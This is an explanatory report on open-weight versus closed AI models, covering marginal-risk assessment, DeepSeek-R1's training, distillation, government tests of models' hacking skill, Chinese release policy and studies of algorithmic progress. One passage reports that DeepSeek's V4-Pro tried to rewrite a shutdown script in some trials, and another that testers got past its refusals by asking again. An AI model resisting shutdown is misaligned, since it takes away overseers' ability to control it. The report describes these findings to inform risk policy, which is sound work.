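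In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, criticised much of the research on misuse for leaving out a comparison. A study might show that an open model can write a phishing email, for instance, without asking whether a criminal could write one just as easily with a closed model or no model at all. They proposed assessing marginal risk in six steps. One of the cases they considered was sexual images of real people made without their consent, where the steps work roughly as follows:

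1. **Identify the threat.** Someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate or a celebrity and posts it online.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** People could already do this with photo-editing software and earlier face-swapping programs, but it took more time or skill.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Websites remove some of the images and some places have laws against them, but victims often get little help.
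4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Open generators make convincing images quickly and almost for free, while the main closed services try to block such requests.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend itself.** Labelling a picture as fake does little for the victim, who is humiliated anyway. Websites can refuse to host models fine-tuned for this purpose, but copies remain.
6. **State the uncertainties.** The answer would change if closed services had poor filters, or if better laws deterred people.

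Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk in this case. They concluded the opposite about using models to find security flaws in software, where attackers already had good automated tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. The framework is less useful for the future models that worried Seger and colleagues, because nobody can yet collect the evidence its fourth step requires.

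In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden asked for an official assessment of AI models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the release of weights at the time or to rule out ever doing so. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence about risks, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to restrict access if one appeared.

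The order had defined the models in question as having at least tens of billions of weights, because it was mainly meant to address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Stable Diffusion, the model behind the best-documented harm, had about one billion, so it was too small to meet the definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

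## 2025 and 2026: open-weight models follow months behind the closed ones

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It did far better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. It also showed that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. But OpenAI published neither the algorithm nor the training problems, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

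Ten weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek put a preview of a similar model online. On 20 January 2025, about four months after o1, it released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, under a licence that let anyone download, alter and sell it. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, about as many as o1.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

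DeepSeek started from V3, a language model it had released a month earlier. It gave V3 problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a simple program could check, but no worked solutions. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct answer, and a further one for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

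A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes the model more likely to write that attempt again if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative. Suppose the model makes four attempts, and one is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. If all four are right or all four are wrong, A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from that problem.

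This method is called GRPO. The usual alternative at the time needed another large network to judge each attempt, so GRPO saved a lot of compute. It raised the model's score on AIME from 15.6 to 71 percent. The attempts grew longer during training, and the model began to check and revise its own work, although nobody had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four steps:

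1. It fine-tuned V3 on several thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It applied GRPO again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model solve many more problems, kept about 600,000 good solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned V3 afresh on all of them.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers to ordinary requests.

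Within days Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the training data and code, which DeepSeek had not released. A later version of DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in *Nature*, put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had reported for V3.

Secrecy may account for only part of OpenAI's four-month lead over DeepSeek, because DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and was already working on the problem. Publishing R1's recipe probably saved DeepSeek's closest competitors little time. On the day R1 was released, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model trained in a similar way, so it cannot have needed DeepSeek's paper. The labs that gained most had no such project of their own, and R1 gave them a tested recipe and a finished model.

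### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

R1 also took much less compute than o1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and gives a speculative figure ten times as high for o1. Gaps of this size are common. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

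A lab in that position can invent better methods than its richer competitors, replicate theirs, or train on their models' outputs. Each approach can close the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. If a new method halves both labs' costs, the richer lab still has ten times as much to work with.

Epoch AI thinks the richer labs probably invent faster. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a richer lab can test more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for prices. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Scarcity encourages invention too. DeepSeek devised GRPO and other ways to save compute, and a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

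Labs can replicate a method even if its inventor doesn't publish it. Several labs followed o1 within months, some with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, during which the leader would move further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works.

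Leading labs also learn from the labs behind them, most easily when those labs publish. A company with ten times DeepSeek's compute could read about GRPO and use it in a much larger training run, so open research by a lab behind the frontier can speed up progress at the frontier.

Distillation most clearly favours the poorer lab, since the richer one has already paid for the model that supplies the answers. DeepSeek demonstrated distillation by fine-tuning smaller models from other companies on R1's output. A 32-billion-weight version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 72.6 percent on AIME, close to R1's 79.8 percent. A 1.5-billion-weight version scored only 28.9 percent, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way.

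Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. This is around a five-thousandth of the estimate for training R1. It excludes the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen and the compute needed to generate the text.

Labs can distil closed models too, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on output from its model Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling another Anthropic model, Fable, to improve its new model, Kimi K3.

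Even if the accusations are true, distillation doesn't fully explain how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. A model usually also needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts to reason well across many kinds of task, and imitation can't replace that. Distilled models may also do better on the usual tests than in general use. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller but doesn't close it.

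### Measuring the lag in months

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a paper that directly measured the gap for one dangerous skill, hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI matched each one to the closed model with about the same score and counted the months between their release dates.

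One part of the study gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. The easiest tasks needed some technical background, and the hardest would usually need someone with more than ten years of experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

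The other part used simulated computer networks. One of them, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and a model has to complete 32 steps to take it over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

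The headline lag of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. V4-Pro lagged by more than that on the simulated network. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, but it has not published those internal tests in full.

Open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each would be less likely to get far. Safeguards were little obstacle, since the testers got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

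The study probably underestimated the open models slightly, because the institute did not tune them for the tests. But the simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-protected company's network, since they had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The study also measured the gap from release dates. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so open models trail the best unreleased models by more than 4 to 7 months.

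AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability become available without safeguards.

### Kimi K3 and the jump of April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with earlier models, so the study could not show how soon an open-weight model would match these two.

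Kimi K3 offered an early indication. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 through its own service and published the weights on 27 July. Before then, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined its hacking skills in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets from reaching the flawed code to taking full control. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results:

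| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps on the simulated network | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found Kimi K3 clearly stronger than GLM-5.2, although it solved none of the problems in Irregular's hardest set.

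A wide gap in scores is compatible with a lag of a few months, because a big jump by the leading models widens the gap at once, while the lag grows only as time passes without an open model catching up. By late July, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about three months old. If an open model had matched them by the autumn, the lag would still have been within the range AISI measured.

To measure the American models' full ability, the testers switched off the safeguards that are meant to block attacks in the public versions. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without resistance. A criminal may therefore have to choose between a weaker model that helps and a stronger one that often refuses.

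The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why Kimi K3 was so much better at ordinary programming than at exploiting flaws. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so text collected from Claude would contain few examples of such hacking. If that is right, a closed model's filters hinder misuse and also keep the blocked skill out of models that imitate it. But nobody has tested the idea, and Moonshot may instead have had too little compute or put less effort into this skill.

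### Releases and restrictions

Companies have changed their minds about open weights in both directions. Zhipu kept its best model closed in 2024, then switched to open weights after seeing how much attention R1 brought DeepSeek. Baidu, the Chinese search company, also cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

Meta, by contrast, moved away from open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", that openness made models safer because more people examined them. Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning its largest open-weight model, Llama 4 Behemoth, for a closed one. By April 2026 it was reportedly planning to keep the weights of its next generation of models private, and it then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba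 has also kept some of its strongest models closed.

Western companies continued to release open-weight models. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026, The Next Web reported. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much.

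Some frontier models became harder to access, even as paid services. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything as capable. This was a staged release like GPT-2's, except that the selected users were meant to repair software as well as study the model. Restricting access also makes distillation harder, because competitors can't collect the model's answers.

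In late November 2026 the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported growing disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether some unreleased models were too powerful to release, and asked whether this was a warning or marketing. Both companies could benefit either way, since calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. But *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic had postponed the start of training its next model from November to January.

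Those delays are the kind of safety pause that Bostrom thought depended on having a lead. A two-month delay is shorter than the 4 to 7 months by which open models trailed in AISI's tests. But closed competitors are much closer to the leader, so open-weight models may not be what limits how long a leading company is willing to wait.

### The cryptographic methods withheld in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to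 resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record, a security news site.

By Shevlane and Dafoe's standards, there is a strong case for withholding the methods, because publishing them now would help attackers immediately and most defenders only later. A defence exists, but organisations have to replace the cryptography in a vast number of systems, which takes far longer than installing a software update.

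Secrecy may not last long, however. Two companies found such weaknesses at about the same time, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too. Competitors also learn from the announcement that there is something to look for, and by Cottier's estimates, that kind of information was the most useful thing they learned about GPT-3. But without the names of the algorithms, they have a much larger area to search.

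Nobody knows when an open-weight model will be able to do the same work. If the lag AISI measured for hacking also held for cryptography, an open-weight model would catch up 4 to 7 months after the release of the models that found the weaknesses. Neither company has released those models. Defenders could therefore have most of 2027 to prepare, but that is only a guess based on a different skill.

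### China's debate about open weights

The strongest open-weight models now come mainly from China, so the future of open weights depends heavily on what Chinese companies and the Chinese government do. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains why Beijing has supported open weights. China has too few advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, and releasing weights gets developers around the world to improve its models for free. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. Government offices, banks and the military can run open-weight models offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

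Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said the company had to release its weights to enter the American market because customers there would not accept a service run by a Chinese company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much compute as the United States and was two years behind as a result. That is much longer than the lag AISI found by comparing individual models' hacking scores, but Liang was talking about the country's compute.

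A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because few people have enough hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale. AISI's cost figures weaken this argument, because attackers can rent access to open models instead of owning the hardware, and a long attempt at taking over a network cost about a dollar with V4-Pro. A hosting company can ban a customer it catches, but the customer can switch to another host or rent machines and run the model there.

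Chinese legal scholars have proposed limits on open release. Huang Li wants the government to ban the release of any model whose weights would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. In May 2026, at a meeting held by a division of China's supreme court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to register it. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and fall under export controls. Technology related to national security would in principle stay closed.

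None of this was law by August 2026. The Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, which would protect China's trade secrets as much as the public.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, doubts that the government has decided whether to restrict these models. He notes that in a speech that July, President Xi Jinping called both for open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks officials are unlikely to restrict weights out of fear that dissidents will use them, because the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He considers an AI-assisted cyberattack on Chinese interests a more plausible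 trigger for restrictions.

### DeepSeek's rules of 3 December 2026

On 3 December DeepSeek set out its own tiers in a 12-page summary of its policy for managing serious risks. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, but it will now approve models separately for its online service and for download, so a model that passes for the service can fail for download.

DeepSeek assesses each model for its potential to aid cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, manipulate people on a large scale, and escape human control. Before releasing any weights, it will repeat the tests without the filters that run on its servers. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation that DeepSeek had commissioned to examine V4-Pro, had just found that the model tried to rewrite a shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the filters and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews'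 *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The model gets a separate tier for each of the four risks:

| Tier | How the model compares | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | weaker than the strongest open-weight model | the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | analysis of how close it comes to set danger limits, protective measures, tests without filters, and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
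| L3 | at least equal to the leading closed models | the analysis must show a documented safety margin, and the committee must approve |

These tiers apply the idea of marginal risk. A model weaker than one people can already download adds little danger, so it gets the lightest check. But the baseline rises whenever someone releases a stronger open model. Suppose DeepSeek used the simulated network from the British tests, where the best open model averaged 17 steps and the leading closed ones 28.5. A new DeepSeek model that averaged 20 would be in L2. If another company then released an open model that averaged 22, DeepSeek's would drop to L1 without becoming any safer.

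DeepSeek seems aware that small increases in risk can add up. According to 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the fullest account of the policy, staff must record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release. But the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and teams, and DeepSeek may invite outside experts but isn't required to. DeepSeek also doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models, so outsiders could see that it had found a safety margin but couldn't check it.

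Like DeepSeek, two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have become more cautious. Both have announced that they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to lower the risk of releasing the weights.

The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), which gave no reason. Readers had saved copies, so its contents are known, but it is unclear whether DeepSeek means to revise the policy, drop it or keep it for internal use.

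## How much shared research sped up progress

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how quickly abilities spread, but not how much sharing research sped up the whole field. Sharing could have sped up AI only if better methods contributed a good deal to progress and publication spread them sooner than they would have spread anyway. Several groups have measured the contribution of better methods, but there is far less evidence on the effect of publishing them.

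### Measuring better methods

Suppose a lab needed 8,000 units of compute to reach a certain score in 2018, and another lab reached the same score with 1,000 units two years later. The methods became eight times as efficient, so the compute required halved three times in 24 months, or once every eight months.

Few pairs of models match this neatly, so researchers fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of a text:

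L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Newer models did better than expected for their size and amount of training text, and Ho and colleagues modeled this as if N and D had grown by an extra fixed percentage every year. On that basis, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same result as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues still found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

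Estimates of the rate of progress depend heavily on what researchers measure. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the compute needed to label 60 percent of ImageNet's pictures correctly on the first guess halves every 7.7 months. For 88 percent, the estimated halving time is about three weeks. Short intervals can also produce absurd rates. If a model uses a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, compounding that gain over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns about this kind of error. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

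*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a subtler problem. Labs decide how much text to train on after seeing how good their methods are, and a lab with excellent methods may stop at a modest amount because it is already ahead. Extra text then seems to do little in the data, and the equation attributes too much of the improvement to the passing years. Experiments that hold the methods fixed put β, which measures how much extra text helps, at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' equation puts it near 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so Whitfill's first rough guess is that the estimate is about nine times too high. But if the labs with the best methods also tend to have the most data, the estimate is too low.

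### Two changes behind most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, put back the older version of one part at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Using a version of Adam instead of an older optimizer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Moving the step that rescales the numbers in each layer saved about as much. A newer way of encoding word order reduced compute by a factor of 1.44, and several other changes saved almost nothing.

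The savings also overlapped. If the effects measured separately multiplied, reversing four of the changes together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.43, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts.

At this small scale, replacing an LSTM, the standard word-by-word network before the Transformer, with a modern Transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers: 3 for better training data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for networks that use only some of their weights on each token. The four factors multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

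Much of the missing gain turned up when they varied the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each family:

L = 1.9 + a / C^b

C is the compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent b was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the modern Transformers, so ten times the compute cuts the loss above 1.9 by 14 percent in an LSTM and by 19 percent in a Transformer. On these curves, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the compute budget for 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early version of the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352.

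The other important change was in how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that a lab with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022 Google's DeepMind published a correction, known as Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, under which the model should be about 2.8 times as large and the text about 3.5 times as much. At the 2023 budget, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

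Together, the Transformer and Chinchilla saved a factor of about 1,300 (352 × 3.7). All the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues count at this scale add a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. (Their paper's abstract gives an older total of 6,930.) Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms. By that measure, the Transformer and Chinchilla account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain (ln 1,300 / ln 3,360 = 7.17 / 8.12).

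Google's laboratories published both the Transformer and Chinchilla, and any competitor could use them. The result fits the view of Delangue and Yudkowsky, who single out the Transformer, better than Donoho's view that some other method would have done about as well. Chinchilla supports the case for openness less clearly, because part of its contribution was correcting a rule that other labs had learned from an earlier publication. But publication also let a competitor find the mistake and publish a correction.

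All of this depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest test runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, and the 2023 budget is about 60,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent years tuning them, as they did with Transformers. Still, the two changes made up most of the gain in every variant Gundlach and colleagues tried. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from work at the University of Chicago. Three improvements that help at any scale together saved a factor of 3.5 on a model with 165 million weights, compared with 10 to 50 or more for the Transformer in large training runs.

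If the pattern is real, published methods mainly benefit those who can afford the most compute, even though anyone can read them for free. Gundlach and colleagues think methods may have improved just 20-fold for someone with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware they expect from ten years of Moore's law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding and describes an extreme case in which an AI's capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. In that case, once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability unless training compute also increases.

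### What "shared" progress includes

This reconstruction ends in 2023, about when the leading labs stopped explaining how they built their models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, cover the next stretch with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models such as o1. They explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with this equation:

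ln(y / (1 − y)) = b₀ + b × log C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds, which rises without limit as the score approaches 100 percent. C is the training compute, and b, estimated at 0.789, is the rise in the log-odds when compute grows tenfold. The period term is the same for every model released in the same part of the study, and the developer term is the same for every model from one company. The remainder is specific to each model.

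With compute and developer held constant, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher than models from the first. Ten times the compute raises the score by 0.789, so the gain between periods equals the gain from using about 7.5 times the compute (10^(0.692/0.789)). Mertens and colleagues call this gain shared algorithmic progress.

Frontier training compute grew far more. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, took about 10^23.9 FLOP to train, and the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, took an estimated 10^27.6, roughly 5,000 times as much. The table shows what affected the best score and how the smallest model from a major developer that could reach 15 percent changed.

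| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, growth in compute was enough to explain the entire rise. Below the frontier, better methods let Nvidia's Minitron 4B match a Google model that had used 50 times as much compute. GPT-4.5's figure of −1.3 makes it look inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, but this relies on an outside estimate because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's compute. If the estimate is too high, GPT-4.5 is more efficient than it looks, and the role of compute is overstated.

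"Shared" here means only that the gain was common to models of the same period, so the 7.5 is not a measure of what openness achieved. A published method that everybody adopts would produce such a gain, but so would a secret method that several companies discover independently, or one that spreads when staff change jobs. Distillation from the same strong model could also improve many developers' models at once. If only one company used a published method well, the equation would put the gain in the developer term.

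The estimate is also fragile. The middle period scored 0.702 above the first, slightly more than the last period, so all of the shared gain had occurred by mid-2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

Developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's models, and 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. These differences may be weaker evidence of valuable secrets than they seem. Mertens and colleagues list good data and distillation from "teacher models" among the possible causes, and a company can distil somebody else's model. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between the better and worse models of the same company, so much of it may come from choices about a particular model rather than from a general secret.

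### Who invented the methods

Tracing where a successful model's methods came from is a more direct way to look for the effects of publication. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two open-weight models whose makers described their training in detail. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow such innovations.

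Companies produced 29 of the 36 methods and academics produced the other 7, including FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention. Twenty-one of the 36 date from 2022 or later, so companies kept publishing useful methods while the leading labs were becoming secretive. DeepSeek invented only 5 of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for its model. Barnett thinks the list probably overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite themselves.

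That is good evidence that DeepSeek used other people's published work, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek needed that work to make progress. Barnett compiled the list from published papers, so it leaves out anything the secretive companies haven't published.

### When access suddenly opened

The best way to isolate the effect of sharing is to look at when something became available and compare the people it helped with similar people it didn't help. Habibi (2025) tried this in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, using Meta's release of LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023, about a week before the weights leaked.

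To estimate how much research people were doing, Habibi counted their weekly contributions on GitHub, where programmers store and edit code. He compared about 6,400 people who had worked on code for papers about language models with about 4,800 contributors to popular projects unrelated to AI. The study covered 21 weeks and excluded Meta's employees.

The calculation is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the language model researchers went from 10 contributions a week to 24 (up 140 percent), while the others went from 10 to 12 (up 20 percent). The method assumes that the researchers' contributions would also have risen by 20 percent without LLaMA, and attributes the other 120 percentage points to the release. Habibi's main estimate was also about 120 percent. The estimate was 135 percent for academics and 89 percent for people in industry, and other time spans and statistical methods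 gave results from 40 to 140 percent.

There are good reasons to doubt these very large effects. Activity among the language model researchers was already rising faster before LLaMA's release, which came three months after ChatGPT's and less than three weeks before GPT-4's. Habibi repeated the analysis with data that stopped before GPT-4 and still found a clear but smaller rise. Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA, and acknowledges that the study cannot support strong claims about cause.

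The way people were selected may have inflated the measured effect. Habibi collected the papers in January 2024, so the first group seems to include people who started working on language models only after the release, and their activity would tend to rise whatever Meta did. The percentages may also make the change look bigger than it was, since the rise was about 0.8 contributions per person per week. GitHub contributions also show only that people were working, since a contribution can be a typo fix or a discovery.

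A cleaner experiment comes from outside AI. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Onco and Cre-Lox, two techniques for producing genetically engineered mice. Researchers who wanted these mice were supposed to sign a licence that limited sharing with colleagues, required yearly reports to DuPont and gave the company a share of any resulting product. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to let academics use the mice under simple, free terms. A third technique, for "knock-out" mice, was also patented, but the University of Utah had never enforced the patent, so access to those mice didn't change.

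In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008) tracked citations to 2,223 articles that each introduced one or more new mice. After the agreements, annual citations to articles about Onco and Cre-Lox mice rose 21 percent relative to the others. The effect grew from 15 percent in the first few years to 32 percent between 2004 and 2006. Most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited the article before, and many of the new papers covered subjects that earlier work on the same mouse had not.

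The design is stronger than Habibi's because the timing surprised the researchers and the comparison group did similar work. But the articles describing the mice were already public. The agreements added access to the animals and the freedom to use them, so the closest parallel in AI is the release of weights. A scientist who could not get a mouse could breed a new line, but that took at least 18 months. Few things in AI take that long to copy, so access may bring less benefit there.

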